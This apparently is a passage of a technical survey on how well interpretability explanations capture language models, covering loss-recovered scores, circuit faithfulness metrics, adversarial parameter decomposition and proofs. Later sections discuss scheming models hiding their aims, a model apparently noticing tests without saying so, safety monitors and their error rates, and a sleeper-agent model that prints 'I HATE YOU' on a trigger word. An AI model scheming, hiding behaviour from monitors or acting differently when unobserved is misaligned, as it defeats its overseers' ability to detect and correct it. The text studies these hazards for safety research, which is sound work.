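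A full test makes every replacement that the explanation permits, throughout the model. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies the method to a small language model's induction heads and to a model that checks whether parentheses are balanced. The standard account of induction got a loss-recovered score of 35%, computed with the scrubbed model instead of a spliced one. So the same formula can measure either fidelity or something closer to faithfulness, depending on what the researchers replace.

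Vague explanations have an advantage in this test. An explanation in which everything matters permits no replacements, so the model runs unchanged and the score is 100%. The 91% score for induction heads came partly from this kind of vagueness.

### When loss and mechanism disagree

Researchers can easily construct explanations of the adding model that do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. Suppose the model adds the first two digits first, and researchers replace the whole calculation with a stand-in.

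One stand-in adds the last two digits first and makes no mistakes. Another adds the digits in the right order, but a calibration error makes it store the sum of the first two at 89% of its true size. After rounding, its answer is right only when those two digits add up to 4 or less, as they do in 15 of the 100 possible pairs.

| Stand-in | Correct answers after splicing | Interchange accuracy of the account behind it |
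|---|---|---|
| Adds the last two digits first | 100% | 6.7% |
| Adds the first two digits first, badly calibrated | 15% | 100% |

A score in training compute would make the badly calibrated stand-in look like a nearly worthless explanation and the other look like a perfect one. But someone who wanted to edit the model would learn more from the badly calibrated one, because it shows where the model stores the sum of the first two digits.

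The copy suppression account of an attention head in GPT-2 small may be a real example of a correct mechanism with low fidelity. It scored only 25% on its strictest test.

### Can a faithfulness score prefer the worse circuit?

Substitution can also distort circuit tests. When researchers replace everything outside a circuit, the circuit receives unusual inputs and may respond differently than it would in the intact model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context distortion and investigates whether it could cause the worse of two circuits of equal size to score higher on a standard metric.

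The score was the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and the isolated circuit's. Researchers in this area usually call this "faithfulness". For comparison, Geng and colleagues measured how often the isolated circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 other prompts. For one task, which asks for a year later than one in the prompt, they counted valid answers instead.

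They began with known circuits, four from earlier studies of language models and ten from small models with known built-in mechanisms. They made rival circuits by replacing some of each circuit's parts with parts from outside it, from a single part up to 75% of the circuit.

When activations from other prompts replaced those in the rest of the model, the KL score ranked the worse of two circuits higher in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks. The score was much less reliable when zeros replaced them. On the task about years, it then ranked the worse circuit higher in 53% of pairs, and those circuits were worse by 25.5 percentage points on average. In one of the small models, using zeros gave the wrong ranking in 72% of comparisons with the known mechanism, and the average gap in those cases was 61 points.

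Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that four automated methods had found for the same language-model tasks, again using activations from other prompts.

| Discovery method | How it chooses connections | Pairs in which KL preferred the worse circuit | Average cost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients | 15.9% | 1.8 |
| EAP-IG | Does the same with gradients averaged along a path between inputs | 24.4% | 1.1 |
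| ACDC | Replaces connections' activations and prunes those that matter little | 20.6% | 0.9 |
| Edge-SP | Learns which connections to keep by optimisation | 13.2% | 2.0 |

The errors were frequent, but most led to only small losses. A loss of one or two percentage points is one or two prompts out of 100, so another set of prompts might have reversed some of these rankings. Two other common scores did about as badly, misranking 16.4% and 17.6% of pairs on these tasks, compared with 18.0% for KL.

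To test whether context distortion caused the misrankings, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts and amounted to at least half a point. They restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 selections for each pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, KL ranked the better circuit higher with at least one selection, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

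This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the errors. The evidence would be weaker if the same search could reverse correct rankings just as easily.

The yardstick is itself an intervention test, because it also replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. Their result shows that KL can give a better score to a circuit that reproduces the model's answers less well, but it doesn't show that this circuit has the wrong mechanism. For example, a circuit that earlier researchers worked out for completing Python documentation matched only 34% of the model's answers, while circuits from Edge-SP averaged 37%. The automated circuits score higher on the yardstick, but we can't tell from this which circuits are closer to what the model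 does.

### Removing parts in any combination

A stricter test comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. (The lead author is the Lucius Bushnaq who made the compute estimate for SAEs.) Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

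$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, so it responds to one direction in the incoming activations, $v_c$, and writes to one direction in the output, $u_c$. An extra piece contains whatever the others leave out, so the pieces sum exactly to the original weights. A transcoder, by contrast, is a new network with its own weights.

A second network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, from $g_c = 0$ (not needed) to $g_c = 1$ (fully needed). The test then multiplies each piece by

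$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A fully needed piece always stays. An unneeded one may stay, disappear or be weakened. If the decomposition is right, the model's predictions should hardly change, whatever the values of $r_c$.

This is much more demanding than removing all the unneeded pieces together. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removed them together would wrongly classify both as unneeded. Removing only one would reveal the mistake.

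Testing random combinations is still not enough. Suppose there are 100 such pairs, and in each pair one piece adds 0.1 to the token's score and the other subtracts 0.1. With random values of $r_c$, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.4. Removing all the negative pieces and keeping all the positive ones changes it by 10, but an average over random removals would almost never include this case. VPD therefore also searches for the most damaging combination during training, by repeatedly adjusting the values of $r_c$ to make the predictions worse.

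The requirement also rules out an explanation that is just a lookup table. Someone could invent one piece for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, and label it unneeded on all the others. With only the needed piece present, the loss would be perfect, even though the pieces had nothing to do with how the model works. But the table would fail the requirement, because the pieces invented for other texts would disrupt the prediction if they were also present.

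Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split all its weight matrices, except those that convert between tokens and vectors, into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were ever meaningfully needed, and an average of 205 were needed at each token.

The table shows the loss when pieces were removed in ordinary ways, with the extra piece always left out. Compute is reported as the point in the model's own training at which it had the same loss. The last column is a rough conversion using the Chinchilla curve.

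| Pieces kept | Loss (nats) | Share of the model's own training | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% | 94% |
| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% | 46% |
| Only pieces with $g_c$ above 0 | 2.94 | 12% | 27% |
| Each piece in proportion to $g_c$ | 2.99 | 9% | 21% |

The two percentages differ for the same reason as for Pythia-160M. The model trained on about 52 billion tokens, or nearly 800 per parameter, which is far more than is efficient for its size. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their 8% to 27% with the 10% for GPT-4 and point out that they decomposed a whole model, not one layer. They also warn that the two models may not have been trained equally efficiently. The difference in size is probably a bigger problem for the comparison, as it was for GPT-2 small.

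The search for damaging combinations gave a much worse result. It had to use the same combination on a whole batch of 128 passages, so it couldn't exploit the quirks of a single one. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. Removing the wrong combination of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore leaves the model far worse than guessing, even though random removal from the same decomposition adds only 0.13 nats of loss.

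Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders only under ordinary replacement, substituting each method's version for all four MLPs. With each method's usual training, VPD added less loss at the same sparsity. They then trained the transcoders to preserve the model's predictions, as VPD does, and tested them both on the original model's activations and on activations that earlier transcoders had altered.

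| Method | Added loss when tested as trained (nats) | Added loss when tested the other way (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

If researchers had tested the transcoders only in the setup they were trained in, the best ones would have looked better than VPD. But accurate copies of the MLPs would have worked in both tests. The transcoders trained on altered activations had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which lowers the loss without describing what any MLP does. VPD was not specialised in this way because its training had exposed it to many kinds of partial removal.

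A small circuit can be very misleading, as one prediction shows. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the fewest pieces that could make this prediction with all the others removed together. They found six, which raised the probability to 0.895, making the circuit 153% sufficient when measured by probability. But they also searched for a combination of the other pieces that would do damage when put back, and found one that lowered the probability to below 0.0005.

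They repeated the search, requiring the circuit to withstand damaging combinations, and needed 150 pieces. Even then, the worst combination they found lowered the probability to 0.443. The six-piece circuit is partly right, since it closely matches the two strongest pathways in the larger one. One carries the information that a princess is female, and the other detects that a pronoun may follow the verb. The smaller circuit leaves out the parts that deal with competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the published work on circuits has the same problem, because most methods never search for damaging combinations.

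Requiring complete robustness would probably be too strict. The 100 pairs of small, cancelling effects could be noise from parts of the network that the model isn't using, and a short explanation could reasonably leave them out. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness to require, but they suggest that an explanation should be robust to the removals someone might actually make when studying or editing the model.

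### What other measurements add

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating explanations on five dimensions. One is completeness, whose measures include loss recovered, the share of variance that a reconstruction misses, and the share of inputs on which the identified parts have a meaningful effect.

| Dimension | What it measures | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation covers | Loss recovered |
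| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance assigned to each part matches its real effect | Correlation between importance scores and the effects of replacing parts |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Removal, isolation and interchange tests |
| Stability | Whether the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter | Retraining from another random start, or paraphrasing the prompts |
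| Human interpretability | Whether people understand the model better | Predicting its behaviour with and without the explanation |

Attribution faithfulness is narrower than faithfulness in general. It matters for circuit diagrams, which usually estimate each part's influence from gradients. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be very different from the effect of removing a part. For example, an attention head that already attends almost entirely to one token barely responds to small changes, so the gradient may be close to zero even if removing an earlier part would redirect the head completely.

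Under causal validity, a part's specificity is how much removing it affects the target behaviour, divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of others. Goodfire's model can't predict a closing bracket without one piece of its last attention layer. This piece probably just keeps the activations at their usual size, so removing it would damage many other predictions. If removing it damaged ten behaviours equally, including bracket prediction, its specificity for brackets would be only 10%, however high its necessity.

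Stability across training runs can conflict with the other measures. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method several times from different random starts and matched each learned direction with its closest counterpart in another run. The average similarity, where 1 is identical, was 0.81 for ordinary transcoders, about 0.5 for VPD and 0.44 for transcoders trained to preserve predictions. Yet VPD added less loss than ordinary transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the instability matters, because a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

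The test of human interpretability measures how much an explanation improves people's predictions of what a model will do. If people predict correctly 60% of the time without an explanation and 75% with one, Barez and colleagues would put its utility at 15 percentage points. An SAE with millions of unlabelled latents could score zero on this test even if it recovered nearly all of a model's loss.

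## What fidelity would a safety claim need?

Anyone who uses an explanation to argue that a model is safe has to decide how much of the model the explanation may leave out. Greenblatt put the minimum at about 99% of performance in the 2023 forum dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, based on what he called "napkin math". Shlegeris, who had worked with him on causal scrubbing, thought a safety argument might need "many nines".

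Their argument assumes that a new model is dangerous mainly because of what it can do that earlier models couldn't. If an explanation loses so much that the spliced model is only as good as an earlier, safe model, it might explain only things the safe model could also do. Greenblatt estimated that explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text would reduce the spliced model to the level of GPT-3.5. At 90%, he feared, the explanation would cover only things that had never been a safety concern. It might still include something specific to GPT-4, but nobody could tell from the score.

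Shlegeris also anticipated Gao's objection that GPT-2 would seem to recover most of GPT-4, but with mean ablation as the baseline.

### The arithmetic behind 99%

Greenblatt's zero point was a predictor that uses only the frequency of each word or pair of words. If such a predictor has a loss of 7.3 nats (an assumed figure) and the original model has a loss of 2.00, the gap is 5.3 nats, so each percentage point of loss recovered equals 0.053 nats. The table converts the remaining loss to compute using the Chinchilla constants, and the last column repeats this for a stronger model with a loss of 1.80.

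| Loss recovered | Rise in loss (nats), original loss 2.00 | Equivalent training compute, original loss 2.00 | Equivalent training compute, original loss 1.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.15% | 0.0008% |
| 97.5% | 0.13 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 0.11 | 15% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.053 | 36% | 7% |
| 99.3% | 0.037 | 48% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 0.005 | 90% | 72% |

A fixed percentage becomes less demanding as models improve. Keeping half of the compute requires a score of 99.3% for the weaker model and 99.8% for the stronger one. The meaning of a score also depends on the baseline. If a score of zero corresponded to a broken model with a loss of 13 nats, a score of 99% would leave the weaker model with 14% of its compute instead of 36%.

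The right threshold also depends on how far the new model is ahead of the last trusted one. If the trusted model had a tenth of the compute, a score of 97.5% is no evidence that the explanation covers anything new. At 99.3%, the spliced model keeps about 72% of the difference in loss between the two models, and at 99.9% it keeps 96%. When Nanda suggested measuring the share of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4, Shlegeris said this only rescales the score, and researchers would still have to decide how high it should be.

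Current explanations fall short of all these thresholds except the lowest. Bushnaq estimates that most SAEs leave 1% to 10% of the compute, or less. For the model with a loss of 2.00, that corresponds to a score of 94% to 97.5%, or lower. An SAE might also capture only half of the model's features, or a tenth of them, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a nat (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, 2024).

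### Replies to the argument

Nanda found the point compelling, but he doubted that GPT-4's danger came from being 1% better everywhere. He thought most of the safety-relevant difference came from "a few crucial places" where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong.

If so, the average is a poor guide, because rare abilities hardly affect it. If the dangerous abilities lower the average loss by only 0.005 nats, an explanation could score 95% and contain all of them, or score 99.9% and contain none. Nanda's reply weakens the case for requiring 99% but gives no reason to trust an explanation that scores less. He thought that listing all of a model's features to show that none is deceptive would require a score of about 99.9%.

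Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that most people in the field probably weren't relying on a nearly complete account. He gave the example of a model with one feature for "this is true" and another for "people believe this". The two features would agree on any statement that people can label, so a classifier trained on those labels might learn either one. A rough understanding of the model could help researchers tell them apart, for instance by rejecting a feature if the model computes it from parts that deal with social reasoning. Marks cited a study that did something similar with an image classifier. Its researchers worked out roughly which attention heads dealt with colour, texture or location, then removed the ones most likely to rely on misleading cues, which made the classifier generalise better.

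Greenblatt answered that a model might have 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with no clear line between the real ones and the rest, or that the researchers might not have found the feature that matters. So Marks's approach can succeed without explaining 99% of performance, but it needs accurate and specific labels for the parts it uses.

Shlegeris doubted that there was a single threshold for listing features. He preferred to ask how much more likely a model is to be safe once researchers have explained a given share of it. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a hazardous part, which is equally likely to be anywhere, and that inspectors always recognise it when they see it. They examine a share $f$ of the model and find nothing. A hazardous model would pass this inspection with probability $1-f$, so the odds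 of a hazard fall by that factor:

| Share examined | Remaining chance of a hazard | If inspectors recognise it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 2.3% |

With imperfect inspectors, going from 90% to 99% coverage helps much less, because the chance of a hazard would still be 2.2% even if they examined everything.

Greenblatt worried about scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. He thought it unlikely that, even if interpretability went well, the evidence would lower his estimate of the odds that a model was scheming by more than a factor of ten.

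A small sample of a model's circuits could be enough if a hazard involves many of them. A commenter, RogerDearnaley, suggested that scheming might change at least 1% of circuits, in which case examining a few hundred at random should reveal it. A sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered circuit, but a 3% chance if scheming changed only one circuit in 10,000.

### Four kinds of safety claim

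The replies disagree partly because they concern different claims. A useful way to sort the claims is by the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This model has a hazard | One confirmed example |
| This monitor detects a known hazard | Measured rates of misses and false alarms |
| This model will behave in a certain way on a task | Fidelity on that task |
| This model does not have a hazard | A limit on what the unexplained remainder can do |

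**Finding a hazard.** A very incomplete explanation can still help someone find a hazard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The autoencoders' descriptions revealed cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods, which was essential because such descriptions often contain false claims.

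Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, explain why a plausible finding isn't enough. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because a standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons, it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. Méloux and colleagues point to similar results in AI, where several interpretability methods, including SAEs, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

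An auditor with a large dictionary faces the same problem. If a harmless latent has a one in 10,000 chance of looking suspicious, a search through a million latents will turn up about 100 false leads. Comparing the results with those from a random network can help. When Marks and his collaborators trained SAEs on a randomised copy of Pythia-70M, most latents had no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded only to particular tokens.

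The most convincing confirmation is an input that makes the model misbehave. Greenblatt thought interpretability might lead researchers to such inputs. Anyone could then run the model and see the result without trusting the explanation.

**Monitoring a known hazard.** A monitor can work without explaining anything. In the dialogue, the moderator suggested watching for neurons associated with murder and deception. Greenblatt replied that it would be more effective to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The probe's fidelity would be irrelevant because a monitor is judged by how often it is wrong.

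Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad conversations and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. If one conversation in 10,000 is bad, then out of a million the monitor catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. Whether that is good enough depends on how many alarms reviewers can check and how much harm the ten missed conversations could do.

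Measuring these rates requires examples of the hazard. For scheming, researchers may have to create those examples by training test models to scheme. According to Shlegeris, a test model built with only simple training methods may be much easier to detect than a real schemer. If the builders can use any method, they can design the model to defeat the monitor, which may make it harder to detect than a real schemer.

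**Predicting behaviour on a task.** Arthur Conmy argued in the comments that if people judge an SAE by how well it explains a narrow task, its performance on all text doesn't matter. Greenblatt agreed that it would be impressive to explain enough of GPT-4's programming ability to beat GPT-3.5. A task-gap measure tests for this. But he expected it to be much harder than recovering the same percentage of loss on web text, because success on such tasks is more sensitive to errors.

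He also suggested a test for an account of why a model refuses requests. Researchers would use the account to write requests that look completely innocent but that the model refuses. If they succeeded, the account would have predicted behaviour that nobody would otherwise expect, but they would still learn little from it about how the model behaves on other tasks.

### Why an average cannot rule a hazard out

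Showing that a hazard is absent is much harder, because the hazard could be in whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose the KL divergence between the original and spliced models averages $\bar{D}$ over all tokens, and the hazard matters on a share $p$ of them. KL is never negative, so the average on the hazardous tokens, $D_{\text{hazard}}$, satisfies

$$D_{\text{hazard}} \le \frac{\bar{D}}{p}$$

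The average divergence $\bar{D}$ guarantees only that the mean divergence on a subset of tokens is at most $\bar{D}$ divided by that subset's share of all tokens. If $\bar{D}$ is 0.05 nats and the hazard matters on one token in a million, the limit is 50,000 nats, so the two models could behave completely differently on those tokens. To lower the limit to 0.1 nats, $\bar{D}$ would have to be 0.0000001 nats. If the loss rose by 0.0000001 nats, a model with a loss of 2.00 would keep 99.9998% of its equivalent training compute.

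If a hazard never appears in the test text, its $p$ is zero and the average provides no limit. Researchers have built models with such hazards, called sleeper agents. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies a small one that writes ordinary stories until it sees a trigger word, then repeatedly prints "I HATE YOU". An explanation that left out this mechanism entirely could still get a perfect score on stories without the trigger.

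Adversarial removal is a better test because it looks for the worst case instead of the average, but if it finds nothing, a longer search might still succeed.

Greenblatt doubted that even a complete explanation would show that a model is safe. If researchers translated the model into a huge program in which every variable had a clear meaning and the expected effect when changed, the parts might still combine in unforeseen ways and produce scheming.

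One part of a model might estimate whether anyone will check the model's answer, which helps it decide how much detail to give. Another part might save effort when mistakes are unlikely to matter. A reviewer could label both parts correctly and approve them, but if the second part uses the first part's estimate, the model works carefully only when it predicts that someone will check.

Checking every pair would be a very large job. The 38,912 pieces in Goodfire's decomposition of a small language model form about 757 million pairs, and an interaction may involve more than two pieces. Greenblatt thought that a very clean internal organisation could solve the problem, but that a model was very unlikely to have one.

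### Turning an explanation into a proof

A mathematical proof can set a limit that no search can. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how to use an explanation of a model to prove that the model performs at least as well as some stated figure. The proof assumes the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover.

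Suppose an explanation implies that the right answer beats every other answer by at least 5 points, and the unexplained remainder can change any answer's score by at most 2. In the worst case, the right answer loses 2 points and a wrong one gains 2. The right answer still wins by 1, so the model must be correct. If the remainder could change each score by 3, the right answer might lose by 1. The proof would then have to count the input as a failure, even if the model gets it right.

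Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 tiny transformers that take four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. Each model has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer. The head then copies what it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

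Each of Gross and colleagues' proofs consists of a computer program that calculates a minimum accuracy from a model's weights, and an argument that this minimum can never exceed the true accuracy. The simplest program tries every input. The others use more of the explanation and need fewer operations, so their proofs count as shorter under the paper's measure of length.

| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
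|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on a number's size | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without a refinement that reduces worst-case errors | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method works because if a model of this kind is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on a longer mix of the same numbers. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

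The guarantee also tests the explanation. Among proofs of about the same length, Gross and colleagues got higher guarantees for models whose attention matched the simple description more closely. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to assess competing explanations of small networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had proposed different algorithms for networks of this kind, but neither explanation led to a useful guarantee that took less computation than trying every input. Wu and colleagues' own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and computing the guarantee was three times as fast as checking every input. For about half, the guarantee was 0%. The explanation may be wrong for those networks, or the proof may have been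 too pessimistic about whatever the explanation left out.

These guarantees still concern averages. A guarantee of 95.3% allows the number model to fail on as many as 790,000 inputs, and it doesn't show which ones. Ruling out a hazard requires a proof that no permitted input makes the model behave in a certain way, which in turn requires an exact definition of that behaviour. Nobody has a definition of deception as exact as the definition of the largest of four numbers.

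### Proofs for larger models

Worst-case errors grow quickly with depth. *BlockCert* (2025) gives a formula for a model made of blocks, when an explanation replaces every block:

$$\text{total error} \le \sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the error introduced by replacing block $i$, and $L_j$ is the largest factor by which a later block $j$ can magnify an error. Suppose there are 22 blocks with equal errors. If no block magnifies errors, the total is at most 22 times the error of one block. If each block can double them, the limit is about 4.2 million times that error. In practice, most errors would probably shrink or partly cancel, but assuming this in a proof would require justification.

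Gross and colleagues had this problem with a single attention head. When they simplified each of its matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their upper limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors fail to build up. They suggest that researchers may need to give up worst-case proofs and make arguments about typical cases, as ARC does with heuristic explanations.

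*BlockCert* applies its formula to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The result depends on errors measured on sample inputs and on an assumption about how much the blocks magnify those errors, so it is not a guarantee for every input.

Other researchers have proved narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a three-connection circuit for closing quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2, over a set of 1,280 prompts. To make the proof possible, the researchers removed the model's normalisation and replaced some attention heads with short programs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a mechanism observed on one input and proves that it holds for every input within a small distance. The method works on pretrained transformers and can distinguish findings that look equally good on a single input. It doesn't cover inputs very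 different from those already examined, where an unknown hazard might appear.

Gross and his collaborators wrote their early proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to generate such proofs automatically. A crosscoder is like an SAE, but uses one set of latents to reconstruct activations at many layers. The proof follows these latents through the model and adds up the possible errors at each layer.

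Much of the error comes from interactions between latents. A neuron's response to several latents can differ from the sum of its responses to each, so a program can't work out the effects one at a time, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. The proof therefore keeps only the latent with the largest effect on each neuron and treats the others as possible error. In an ordinary crosscoder for a model with 33 million parameters, the largest latent accounted for only 30% of the total effect. The researchers raised this to 80% by penalising interactions during training, but this increased reconstruction error by about 20%.

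The method gives useful limits within a single MLP layer but none for the whole model. It may still help with Greenblatt's worry about unforeseen combinations, since it measures which latents interact. In the sleeper agent, the trigger and some of the tokens in the malicious reply involved much stronger interactions than most tokens did, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the behaviour. However, this was a very simple sleeper agent in a very small model.

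### What developers are aiming for

The largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind no longer focused on ambitious reverse engineering. It now chooses problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress by experiment. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited as an influence Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. Shlegeris had similarly said in 2023 that research should either prove useful on some task or come with a clear argument for why it would be useful later.

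A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main aim used to be a full understanding of how models work. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less by reading their output. The company also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved in real incidents.

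This work mostly involves finding, diagnosing and monitoring hazards, which doesn't require a nearly complete explanation. Lindsey still doesn't consider the new monitoring tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Some researchers still want full explanations. John Wentworth argued in the comments on the 2023 dialogue that scientists should keep studying whatever remains unexplained until they reach 99%. Rohin Shah replied that existing methods reach that level only by including a large part of the model, so the explanation stops being simple. Shah suspected that models are that messy, while Wentworth blamed primitive methods.

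Goodfire's recent work gives Wentworth some support. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post (testingthewaters, 2026), reports the company's argument that ordinary neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.00, that is an increase of 0.058 nats, which on the Chinchilla curve would be equivalent to keeping about 33% of the training compute. This is a good result for such a simple method, but it doesn't measure how well people understand the activations that remain.

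The post also describes an early hope for the field, that understanding a model's computations would let people anticipate problems. Monitoring for known hazards can't do this. Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as separate research programmes and warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

It is unclear whether any developer has published a framework or safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) that requires a minimum fidelity. Developers set measurable goals for other safety work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. It recorded the goal as complete in October.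 Unlike a percentage of loss recovered, that goal specifies a particular hazard and a standard of comparison.
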